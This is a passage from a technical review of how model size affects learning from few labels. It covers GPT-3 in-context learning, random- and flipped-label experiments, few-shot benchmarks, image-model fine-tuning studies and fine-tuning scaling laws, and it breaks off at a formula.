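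The newest comparison of this kind, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026), includes two trained models of very different sizes. It measured how many labels a model needs to overtake Jev, a hosted model that chooses among options without any training on the task. DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with over 400 million parameters, needed 100 to 250 labels on hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 on HWU64, where each request to a home assistant came with 21 or 22 possible types. On CLINC150, a similar dataset with 18 or 19 options per request, it did not clearly overtake Jev even with the full training set of about 15,000 examples.

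Qwen3.5-4B, a decoder with roughly ten times as many parameters, needed at most 100 labels on two of the five datasets and at most 2,500 on all of them, though its lead on CLINC150 was marginal. This suggests that a larger trained model can work with fewer labels. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because DeBERTa is an encoder with a new head and Qwen is a decoder with a LoRA correction. Iqbal and colleagues also chose settings on the full development sets. The hate speech development set has 1,921 labels, many more than the 100 to 250 that DeBERTa trained on.

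## Examples in the prompt: what size adds when nothing is trained

In-context learning involves no further training, so any gain from size has to come from pre-training. GPT-3 is the best-known evidence for such a gain. Brown and colleagues pre-trained eight sizes of the model on 300 billion tokens each and tested them with no examples, one example and many examples. Across 42 benchmarks, the average few-shot score rose faster with size than the average zero-shot score. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at learning from a prompt, but warn against treating this average as a rigorous benchmark.

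### Eight sizes of GPT-3

The table gives GPT-3's average score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks that includes BoolQ, RTE, CB and WiC. The last column leaves out WiC and CB.

| Parameters | No examples | 1 example | 32 examples | Gain from 32 examples | Gain without WiC and CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 40.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 | 9.6 | −1.4 |
| 350M | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.2 | 8.8 | −0.6 |
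| 760M | 46.8 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 | −1.1 |
| 1.3B | 49.6 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 10.4 | −1.8 |
| 2.7B | 50.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 | 14.2 | 4.4 |
| 6.7B | 52.3 | 59.7 | 63.6 | 11.3 | 1.9 |
| 13B | 54.4 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 12.5 | 2.2 |
| 175B | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 | 15.0 | 6.6 |

The gain from examples grows unevenly with model size, and part of the gain has little to do with learning the task. On WiC, every version scored zero without examples, although guessing would give 50%. With 32 examples they scored between 50% and 55%, so they had probably learned only what an answer should look like. This adds 6 or 7 points to the average gain at every size. CB has a similar problem. Without examples, seven of the eight versions scored below the 33% expected from guessing.

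Without these two tasks, the examples slightly lower the average for the four smallest models and raise it for the four largest. The answer-format problem therefore hides some of the effect of size instead of creating it.

The pattern does not hold on every task. Even at 175 billion parameters, examples barely changed the score on HellaSwag (78.9 to 79.3), where the model picks the most likely ending of a passage, or on the harder ARC science questions (51.4 to 51.5). On ReCoRD the score fell from 90.2 to 89.0. On the third round of ANLI, a harder test of the same kind as MNLI, the smaller versions stayed near chance with 50 examples and the largest reached only 40.2. Brown and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 is generally weak at comparing two sentences, which would fit its score in CLUES, where it performed at chance on MNLI.

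Examples helped most on some artificial tasks. In one, the model has to recover a word that has a random symbol or space inserted between all its letters. Adding 100 examples to the prompt raised accuracy from 0.9% to 27.3% at 13 billion parameters and from 8.3% to 67.2% at 175 billion. Such puzzles are probably rare in pre-training text, so these gains are better evidence of learning from the prompt than gains on film reviews would be.

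### A higher score with a smaller gain

On closed-book TriviaQA, the largest GPT-3 scores highest but gains less from 64 examples than the 13-billion-parameter version.

| Parameters | No examples | 64 examples | Gain from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 4.2 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| 1.3B | 19.7 | 32.1 | 12.4 |
| 13B | 41.8 | 57.5 | 15.7 |
| 175B | 64.3 | 71.2 | 6.9 |

The larger model's lead with 64 examples is its lead without examples plus the difference between the two gains:

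$$\underbrace{71.2 - 57.5}_{13.7} = \underbrace{(64.3 - 41.8)}_{22.5} + \underbrace{(6.9 - 15.7)}_{-8.8}$$

The examples narrowed the larger model's lead over the 13-billion-parameter model, so its higher few-shot score does not show that it learned more from them. The larger model had less room to improve, but that does not fully explain the narrowing, because the examples removed only 19% of its errors, compared with 27% of the smaller model's. The examples may mainly have helped the smaller model to give answers it had already learned.

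The result depends on the dataset. On Natural Questions, which is also closed-book, putting 64 examples in the prompt added 15.3 points for the model with 175 billion parameters and 13.2 points for the one with 13 billion.

### Examples with random labels

If a model learns a task from the examples in its prompt, wrong labels should hurt its performance. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on six decoder-only models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3. Each prompt contained 16 examples, and each example's label was replaced with one drawn at random from the possible labels.

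Each model was used in two ways, giving 12 set-ups. The "direct" method picks the label that is most probable given the text. The "channel" method picks the label that makes the text most probable. In nearly all the set-ups, random labels lowered the score by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups Min and colleagues tried, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the direct method. Showing texts without labels, or labels without texts, was about as bad as showing no examples. Min and colleagues conclude that examples mainly show the model what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible and how to format them. A model can pick these up from a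 few examples, which may be why scores rose little beyond eight. Gemma-2's in-context scores also hardly changed between 30 and 150 examples.

The averages understate how much labels matter. With the direct method, three of the models were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets, and random labels cannot lower the accuracy of a model already at chance. The team tested GPT-3 on only six datasets, including RTE and MRPC, which both require comparing two sentences.

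Some individual results were much worse. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. In a two-class task, about half of the random labels are still correct, so Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. With these labels, GPT-J's classification score dropped by nearly 10% but stayed above its score without examples. They also cite later work by Kim and colleagues, in which reversed labels substantially lowered classification scores.

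### Flipped labels and meaningless ones

Reversing every label gives a clearer test than randomising the labels. Suppose a model classifies 90% of film reviews correctly, and is then given a prompt in which every good review is labelled "negative" and every bad one "positive". It will still score 90% against the true answers if it ignores those labels, but 10% if it follows them perfectly.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test with 16 examples per class. Small models' scores changed little. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the flipped labels. The lowest score among Google's PaLM models (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) was 31%.

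They also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". A model then cannot use the meaning of the labels, so it has to learn from the examples which kind of text goes with which word. Larger models lost less accuracy from this change and improved more as the researchers added examples. On RTE, the two smaller PaLM models stayed around chance, while the largest scored well above it.

This is stronger evidence than GPT-3's averages that larger models learn more from examples. With meaningless labels, every model should start at chance, as in classic fine-tuning with a random head, so a higher score means the model learned more from the prompt. The PaLM comparison also isolates the effect of size fairly well because the three models had the same training data and procedure.

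Size also helped on a task without language. The researchers showed Codex, OpenAI's family of models for code, 32 lists of 16 numbers labelled "foo" or "bar" according to a hidden linear rule. The largest model beat guessing by 19 points on new lists, and no smaller model beat guessing by more than 9.

The number of parameters alone does not determine whether a model follows flipped labels. The accuracy of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters fell only to the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues class it as "small" because it behaved like the smaller models, so the claimed link between size and following flipped labels is partly circular. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, which was also trained differently from GPT-3.

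Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, also changed the results. None of the instruction-tuned PaLM models scored below random guessing when the labels were flipped. With "foo" and "bar" as the labels, however, instruction tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 9.6 points, almost to the level of the 62-billion-parameter model without it.

### Small models do respond to flipped labels

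Experiments with newer models weaken the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows how accurately one of them, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, predicted the true labels. For tasks with more than two classes, flipping means replacing each label with that of another class.

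| Dataset | No examples | 8 correct examples | 8 flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| AG News | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
| MNLI | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 |
| QQP | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |

On SST-2, eight examples with flipped labels lowered the model's accuracy by 43 points, and the model followed the flipped labels on about half of the reviews. On QQP, flipped examples raised accuracy by 31 points, which fits Min and colleagues' view that even wrongly labeled examples can show a model how to approach a task. Correct labels therefore matter much more on some tasks than on others, even for the same model.

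Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot override the usual meaning of labels, partly because the models' "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can do that, so the rate would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures still show that Llama failed to reverse its answers consistently with eight examples. On sentiment tasks, one flipped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the 32 examples that Wei and colleagues used might have lowered it further.

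*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters improved with more examples on some tasks with flipped labels, such as one where "hate" became "non-hate". A model can improve this way without following the flipped labels most of the time, so larger models may still be better at reversing their answers completely.

### Four patterns on one news dataset

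Recent models do not always benefit from examples. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, gave five models up to eight examples and asked them to sort 200 AG News articles into four topics. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the topics and multiplied by 100.

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
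| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

The paper describes four patterns:

- Gemini and GPT-4o-mini start high and gain a little, though not by a statistically significant amount.
- The 8-billion-parameter Llama needs one example to do well, then collapses with eight.
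- Llama 4 Scout is best without examples and moves up and down below that score when it has them.
- The 70-billion-parameter Llama drops by 27 points with two examples and partly recovers with five.

Here the effect of size depends on the number of examples. The 70-billion-parameter Llama leads the 8-billion one by 38 points with no examples, trails it by 23 with two, and leads again by 23 with eight. The two models come from different Llama releases, so they differ in more than size.

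The scores also depend on the parser, the program that extracts a topic from the model's answer. With the original parser, the larger Llama scored 25.6 with five examples because the parser found no topic in 76% of the model's answers. A new parser raised the score to 78.5. Dwivedi and Soni blame the failures on long answers that gave the topic at the end, but this doesn't match their published code, in which the original parser searched the whole answer for a topic name and should have found it there.

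The new parser can make a different mistake. It accepts the first topic word it finds, so an answer that mentions "world leaders" before choosing "Business" would count as "World". The researchers also limited answers to 20 tokens, which could cut off a long answer before the topic appeared. They attribute the larger Llama's remaining drop to examples that prompt it to deliberate instead of naming a topic. They did not test this, and parsing errors could explain some of the drop.

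The choice of examples is another possible cause. Prompts with one, two or three examples cannot show all four topics, which may steer a model towards the topics it has seen. The study used one fixed set of examples, so its confidence intervals cover the choice of test articles but not the choice of examples. Krishna Kumar's results suggest that the choice of examples matters, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached 85.6% accuracy on the same dataset with eight examples. Its collapse to 55.3 was therefore probably due to the particular set-up rather than a general limit of the model.

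### When more examples hurt

In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) tested longer prompts, with up to 160 examples. Seven models classified software requirements as functional (what the program should do) or non-functional (such as how fast or secure it should be). For each new requirement, the researchers selected labelled examples with similar wording, so a prompt with five examples could draw on a much larger set of labels.

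The table covers six of the models. The scores are F1 on the PROMISE dataset, using the number of examples that worked best for each model. The last column describes how results on PURE, a larger dataset, changed as the number of examples grew.

| Model | Parameters | Best score on PROMISE | Effect of more examples on PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 95 | Levels off |
| GPT-4o | Not disclosed | 93 | Peaks, then declines |
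| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 95 | Peaks, then declines |
| Mistral | 7B | 91 | Keeps improving |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 93 | Peaks, then declines |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 48 | Declines from the start |

On PURE, performance usually peaked at around 5 to 20 examples. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model may need about 8 billion parameters to use examples well. The large gap between the two Llama models supports this, but the other models do not fit that threshold. Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, keeps improving as examples are added, and Gemma, with 4 billion, matches GPT-4o.

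On a harder, 12-class version of the task, both Llama models and Gemma got much worse with many examples. The GPT models showed no significant drop, and DeepSeek-V3 improved between 120 and 160 examples. The largest models may therefore handle long prompts better, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama declined along with the smaller models. The smaller Llama made some of its errors by assigning several classes to a requirement that should have only one.

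Both datasets contain software requirements, and their labels follow definitions that a model may have learned differently. GPT-4o scored 76 on the 12-class task. After Tang and colleagues relabelled the data to match a newer industry standard, GPT-4o reached 90.5, the best score of the seven models. They think it had learned the newer definitions in pre-training, but the relabelled task also had nine classes instead of 12, which would make it easier.

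## Image models, where larger networks gained more from fewer labels

The strongest evidence against the CLUES finding comes from images. In *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned 13 networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of ImageNet's labels. They found the fewer the labels, the more a larger network helped. Their method, SimCLRv2, is a form of classic fine-tuning, the approach that left the CLUES models near chance on film reviews and sentence pairs.

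### Learning from images without labels

The networks are ResNets, which pass an image through 50 to 152 layers of small filters. Pre-training uses all 1.28 million ImageNet images but none of the labels. The program makes two altered copies of each image by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. The network turns each copy into a vector, and a few extra layers on top, called the projection head, turn that into a second vector, $z$. If copies $i$ and $j$ come from the same image, the loss is

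$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\,\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau}}$$

Here $\text{sim}$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch. With 4,096 images per batch, the network must pick the matching copy from more than 8,000 candidates. Colours and framing are unreliable clues, so the network has to represent what the image shows.

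Earlier work discarded the whole projection head before fine-tuning, but Chen and colleagues kept the first of its three layers when they had 1% or 10% of the labels. They then trained all the weights to predict the 1,000 classes. With 1% of the labels, this training took about 750 updates, compared with about 20 for classic fine-tuning in CLUES.

### Accuracy with 1%, 10% and 100% of the labels

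| Network | Parameters | 1% (12,811 labels) | 10% (128,116 labels) | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24M | 57.9 | 68.4 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 43M | 62.1 | 71.4 | 78.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 58M | 64.0 | 73.0 | 79.3 |
| ResNet-152, double width | 233M | 70.2 | 76.6 | 81.1 |
| ResNet-152, triple width, selective kernels | 795M | 74.9 | 80.1 | 83.1 |

From the smallest network to the largest, the score rises by 17.0 points with 1% of the labels, 11.7 with 10% and 6.8 with all of them. The largest network also has selective kernels, an attention mechanism that improves accuracy for a given number of parameters. Adding them to ResNet-50, along with a few related design changes, raises its score with 1% of the labels from 57.9 to 64.5, a larger gain than tripling its depth gives. Among networks without selective kernels, increasing the size from 24 million to 233 million parameters still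 adds 12.3 points with 1% of the labels, 8.2 with 10% and 4.8 with all of them.

Chen and colleagues warn that this pattern may partly reflect a ceiling effect. A rough check is to measure the share of errors removed by going from the smallest network to the largest, which is 40% with 1% of the labels, 37% with 10% and 29% with all of them. The trend is still there, but it is much weaker than when measured in percentage points.

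Keeping part of the projection head probably didn't cause the trend either. It helps most when labels are few, and it helps small networks more than large ones, so it should have narrowed the gap between them with 1% of the labels.

A network with about ten times the parameters also needed only a tenth of the labels to reach about the same score. With 10% of the labels, the 233-million-parameter network scores 76.6, about the same as the 24-million-parameter network with all of them.

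### Passing the result to a smaller network

In the last stage of SimCLRv2, called distillation, a fine-tuned network (the teacher) predicts class probabilities for the unlabelled images, and a second network (the student) trains to match them. With 1% of the labels, distillation raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 57.9% to 73.9%. The largest network reached 76.6% when it was its own teacher, so distillation cut its lead over ResNet-50 from 17 points to 2.7.

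Most of this benefit comes from the unlabelled images. In a separate test with a smaller teacher, a ResNet-50 student scored 12.3 when it trained only on the 1% of labels, 23.6 when it also matched the teacher on those images, and 69.0 when it matched the teacher on the unlabelled images too. A large network therefore seems to help in learning the task from few labels, but a small network can store most of what the large one learned. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn more general features, some of which are more likely to suit the task, but say this needs more work.

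### From one image per class to the full dataset

In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) pre-trained ResNets on labelled images, then used standard fine-tuning on tasks with as few as one label per class. They chose the settings by a fixed rule, with 500 updates for every task that had fewer than 20,000 labels.

The largest network, which has 928 million parameters, was pre-trained on 300 million images with noisy labels. It reached 72.0% on ImageNet with five labels per class and 76.8% with ten. Larger networks did little better than smaller ones when pre-trained on only 1.28 million images, but with large pre-training datasets they did better even with one label per class.

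In the GitHub repository *big_transfer*, oalee republishes results that the team released with its code. The networks were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a set of 14.2 million images. The table compares ResNet-50 with a double-width ResNet-152, which has roughly ten times as many parameters. The datasets have 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, and the two smaller label counts for each dataset are one and five per class.

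| Dataset | Total labels | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152, double width | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 57.9 | 55.5 | −2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 82.3 | 85.8 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 97.4 | 98.5 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 35.2 | 36.8 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 86.6 | 91.3 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 18.4 | 24.5 | 6.1 |
| ImageNet | 5,000 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 13.9 |
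| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 80.7 | 85.2 | 4.5 |

On all three datasets, the gain in points is largest at five labels per class and smaller with fewer or more. With only 10 or 100 labels in total, there is no clear gain. ResNet-50 runs on 10 labels ranged from 45.8 to 65.7, and with a second version of the code the larger network was 2.6 points ahead instead of 2.4 behind. The ImageNet figures seem to come from single runs, but a 14-point gap is probably too large to be chance.

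Measured by the share of errors removed, however, the larger network's advantage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is greater with more labels, the reverse of the SimCLRv2 result. The share rises from 20% with 50 labels to 42% with all labels on CIFAR-10, and from 19% with 500 labels to 35% with all labels on CIFAR-100.

These figures seem to conflict with the team's report that larger networks do better even with one label per class. The pre-training data may explain the difference, since that report concerns large pre-training datasets, the biggest of which has about 20 times as many images as ImageNet-21k.

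### When a larger network needs more pre-training images

In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) measured how the amount of pre-training data changes the benefit of a larger model. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The team pre-trained these models on 30 million to 3 billion images with noisy labels.

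For the few-label tests, they froze each model and fitted a linear classifier to its output vectors. If the rows of $H$ are the vectors for the labelled images and the rows of $Y$ mark their classes, the classifier's weights are

$$W = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top Y$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the weights small. This formula gives the best weights directly, so no random starting weights or failed training runs can affect the score.

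The table shows accuracy with five ImageNet labels per class, or 5,000 in total, at the best point in each model's pre-training.

| Pre-training images | 5.5M parameters | 22M | 86M | 303M | Gain from 86M to 303M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 48.2 | 63.2 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 0.7 |
| 300 million | 49.0 | 64.5 | 73.6 | 77.5 | 3.9 |
| 1 billion | 48.3 | 64.0 | 74.3 | 79.1 | 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 47.6 | 64.1 | 74.3 | 79.8 | 5.5 |

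The smallest model does not improve with a hundred times more pre-training images, while the 303-million-parameter model gains 10 points. Comparing the two largest models using only the 30-million-image dataset would have suggested that size barely matters.

With too few pre-training images, longer pre-training can even make the larger model worse than the smaller one when labels are few. After more than 500 passes through the 30 million images, the 303-million-parameter model scored 63.1 with few labels, while the 86-million-parameter model scored 67.2. But when Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on all of ImageNet's labels, the larger one led by 85.6 to 84.9. The larger model's features had become worse for a simple classifier with few labels, but they were still useful for full fine-tuning.

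The same kind of reversal can appear with full supervision. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced these models, compared a 303-million-parameter model with an 86-million-parameter one. After pre-training on ImageNet alone, the larger model had lower ImageNet accuracy than the smaller one, 76.5% to 77.9%. After pre-training on 300 million images, it had higher accuracy, 87.1% to 84.2%.

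Zhai and colleagues conclude that larger models are more "sample efficient", but the samples they count are pre-training images, not labels for the new task. At ten labels per class, the smallest model needed nearly 100 times as many pre-training images to match the 303-million-parameter one. Comparing their results at five and ten labels per class is a better test of whether size matters more with fewer task labels. After pre-training on 3 billion images, going from 5.5 million to 303 million parameters gains 32.2 points with five labels per class and 29.4 with ten. The larger model makes 61% fewer errors in both cases, so its relative advantage didn't change.

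### Recent image models

Researchers still use few-label tests. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) fine-tunes whole models on the same 1% of ImageNet. However, size comparisons in recent model families often use far more labels.

*DINOv3* (2025) froze each model in a family of self-supervised vision transformers and trained a linear classifier on its features, using all of ImageNet's training labels. As the models grew from 21 million to 840 million parameters, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 90.3% on ImageNet's test images with corrected labels, and from 50.9% to 78.6% on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. As with the OPT language models, size helped much more on unfamiliar examples. But these models were distilled from a 7-billion-parameter model, so the accuracy gap between small and large ones may differ from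 the gap between models pre-trained independently.

*Are Vision Foundation Models Foundational for Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation?* (2026) reports generally small gains from larger backbones in DINOv2 and DINOv3, whether the models were frozen or adapted with LoRA. The task is to mark structures in microscope images. Every pixel has a label, so even a handful of images provides far more labels than 30 film reviews.

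### Why the results for text can differ

The number of labels is the best-supported explanation. The networks in Kolesnikov and colleagues' released results all use classic fine-tuning, and the gain from size is unclear at 10 and 100 labels but clear at 500. This resembles the RoBERTa results on MNLI, where the larger model had no lead at 30 labels and its biggest lead at 500. SimCLRv2 may have started with enough labels that the gain from size was already shrinking as more were added. Even with 1% of the labels, its smallest network scores 57.9%, while guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%.

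There is no single number of labels at which size starts to help, though. Chen and colleagues also pre-trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned them on 250 labels, and the larger networks often did better. Zhai and colleagues found a clear gain with only 185 labels, five for each of 37 cat and dog breeds. Their models were pre-trained on 3 billion images, and accuracy rose from 83.2% with 5.5 million parameters to 96.3% with 303 million.

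Freezing the model could also help larger networks, because it avoids any damage that fine-tuning with a randomly initialized head does to their features. This can't explain the SimCLRv2 or Big Transfer results, since both teams trained all the weights. It might explain part of the gain in vision transformers, but none of the three studies compares freezing with fine-tuning across sizes on the same few labels. With all of ImageNet's labels, Chen and colleagues found that the largest network beat the smallest by 8.1 points with frozen features and by 6.8 with fine-tuning, a small difference.

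The image and CLUES results may also differ partly because the image studies compare sizes within one model family, while most CLUES comparisons mix families. Differences in pre-training can hide the effect of size. In *LeJEPA* (2025), a 0.3-billion-parameter model with a newer training method outperformed I-JEPA, an earlier model twice its size, when both were frozen and transferred to new tasks. But the two RoBERTa models share a family and still tied at 30 labels, so mixing families can't fully explain the CLUES result.

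The image networks may also have had pre-training that suited their tasks better. SimCLRv2 pre-trained on the same images it later learned to classify, and ImageNet-21k includes ImageNet's classes. BERT pre-trained on books and Wikipedia rather than on pairs of sentences with a logical relation to judge. A closer match could let a larger network outperform a smaller one with fewer labels, but these studies did not vary the match alone while keeping the network and labels fixed.

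## Scaling laws that join model size and number of labels

To reconcile the conflicting results on model size, a scaling law must hold for both thirty labels and a million. Most published laws cover only large label counts. Newer laws also cover smaller counts, but their predictions conflict on how the gain from model size changes at those counts.

### Why a power law breaks down with few labels

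The learning curve in the background section has a floor of 5%, an exponent of 0.3 and an error of 25% at 100 labels. It gives an error of 45% at 10 labels, 50% at just under 7 and 85% at one. The predicted error grows without limit as the number of labels approaches zero, but the real error on film reviews levels off near 50%.

This fault also distorts comparisons between model sizes. Suppose a larger model has the same floor and exponent but an error of 20% at 100 labels, so it leads by 5 points. The formula predicts a lead of 10 points with 10 labels and 20 points with one, but the lead disappears if both models are guessing. The multiplicative law for fine-tuning has this problem. So does the similar law in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, which fits search models trained on 5,000 to 320,000 labelled pairs very closely but does not cap error at chance level.

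### A flat start before the curve falls

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, found that power laws can fail even with thousands of examples. They fine-tuned 30 models with 60 million to 6.7 billion parameters on three text-to-text tasks: English–Chinese translation, news headline writing (Gigaword), and FLAN, a mixture of many tasks phrased as instructions. They doubled the training set repeatedly, from 200 examples to about 1.6 million, and measured the average loss per token of the answer.

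Many of the curves started out shallow and then steepened. On FLAN, the smallest GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI decoder, had a loss of 4.39 with 200 examples and 3.83 with 6,400, a fall of 13%. Another 32-fold increase, from 51,200 examples to 1.6 million, cut the loss by 40%. A power law with a floor can't produce this shape on logarithmic axes, because it is steepest at the start and flattens as the loss approaches the floor. The team's rectified law adds one term to the denominator:

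$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

$D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and $E$ is the loss floor. The exponent $\beta$ controls how quickly the loss falls as examples are added, and $B$ scales the part of the loss that more examples can remove. $D_l$, the "pre-learned data size", represents what the model already learned about the task in pre-training. $E$, $\beta$, $B$ and $D_l$ all differ between models and tasks.

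An example with invented values shows how the flat phase arises. With $B = 300$, $D_l = 100$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $E = 1$, the loss with no examples is $300/100 + 1 = 4$. A hundred examples raise the denominator only from 100 to 110, so the loss is still 3.73. At 10,000 examples the denominator is 200 and the loss is 2.5, and at a million the loss is 1.27. On logarithmic axes, the curve is steepest at 40,000 examples.

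The rectified law had an average fitting error of 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the older formula, which also has four constants. For OPT-6.7B on FLAN, the two formulas fit equally well because that model's curve had no visible flat phase from 200 examples onwards.

$D_l$ is related to the effective data transferred that Hernandez and colleagues measured, but it isn't a number of examples, because the formula adds it to $D^{\beta}$, not $D$. $D_l$ alone also doesn't show how much a model learned in pretraining. With the other constants fixed, a larger $D_l$ makes the flat phase last longer, yet Lin and colleagues report that it ends earlier for stronger models, so the other constants must change too.

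The experiments skip the range from 1 to 199 examples, where loss can fall a lot. OPT-6.7B's loss on FLAN was 4.44 before fine-tuning, 2.02 after 200 examples and 1.70 after 1.6 million, so the first 200 examples produced almost 90% of the total improvement. The loss of T5-v1.1-base, a version of T5 trained only on unlabelled text, fell from 28.8 to 4.0 with the same 200 examples. A uniform guess over its vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens would have a loss of only 10.4, so before fine-tuning the model gave the correct tokens much less probability, on average, than a uniform guess would. The first examples probably taught these models what an answer looks like, and the flat phase begins after that.

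### Why early results picked the wrong model

Lin and colleagues wanted to predict which model would be best after fine-tuning on the whole dataset. The table shows how well several predictors correlated with the final results, where 1 is perfect and a negative number means the predictor tended to rank worse models higher. The last two rows use 1/512 of the data, or about 3,200 examples.

| Predictor | FLAN | Translation | Headlines |
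|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | −0.21 | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| Performance before fine-tuning | −0.11 | 0.07 | −0.49 |
| Performance after about 3,200 examples | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| The team's method | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

A single small sample gives only one point on a learning curve, which is not enough to determine the curve's slope. The next table gives the FLAN losses of five models.

| Model | Parameters | 200 examples | 12,800 | 204,800 | 1.6 million |
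|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 4.386 | 3.546 | 2.449 | 1.791 |
| GPT-2-xl | 1.5B | 3.306 | 2.774 | 2.058 | 1.555 |
| OPT-350M | 331M | 3.203 | 2.686 | 2.131 | 1.663 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.7B | 2.021 | 1.865 | 1.770 | 1.697 |
| T5-v1.1-base | 247M | 4.012 | 2.903 | 2.119 | 1.528 |

OPT-6.7B has the lowest loss of all 30 models at 200 examples, but T5-v1.1-base, which has 1/27 as many parameters, has a lower loss than OPT-6.7B by the end.

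The team's method also uses the slope. It fine-tunes a model on the available examples, then on half of them, then on a quarter, and fits a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes. When a new point falls too far from the line, the method treats it as part of the flat phase, stops, and extends the line to the full dataset. Fitting the whole rectified law to the same points gave lower correlations on FLAN and headlines (0.37 and 0.79), even though the law describes complete curves well. The flat part of a curve contains little information about where the curve will end.

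The poor correlation with size is weaker evidence against large models than it looks, because loss per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens, and the 30 models use several vocabularies. In the translation task, the 60-million-parameter T5-small had a loss of 1.25 after 200 examples, while mT5-large, a multilingual model 20 times as big, had 2.84. T5-small almost certainly hadn't learned to translate better. Its vocabulary has almost no Chinese characters, so T5's tokenizer turns most of a Chinese sentence into the same "unknown" token, which is easy to predict.

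Some results are strange even within one model family. After 1.6 million translation examples, OPT-6.7B had a loss of 1.74 and OPT-350M had 0.88, though both use the same vocabulary and pre-training text. A larger model would not normally have twice the loss of a smaller one, so something in the fine-tuning set-up probably raised the larger model's loss.

The GPT-2 family shows a more ordinary pattern, with the largest gain from size at the smallest number of examples tested, as in the Gemma-2 experiments. On FLAN, the loss gap between its largest and smallest versions shrank from 1.08 with 200 examples to 0.24 with 1.6 million. In relative terms, the larger model's loss was 25% lower with 200 examples and 13% lower with 1.6 million. But this gain is in loss, and it was measured on models that kept their word-prediction layer and had at least 200 examples.

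### A ceiling at chance and a best model size

In *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), Bryant and Liu give loss a ceiling as well as a floor, and they allow a model to be too large for its data. Their law is

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{T^{\beta}} + \frac{c\,N^{\gamma}}{D^{\delta}}$$

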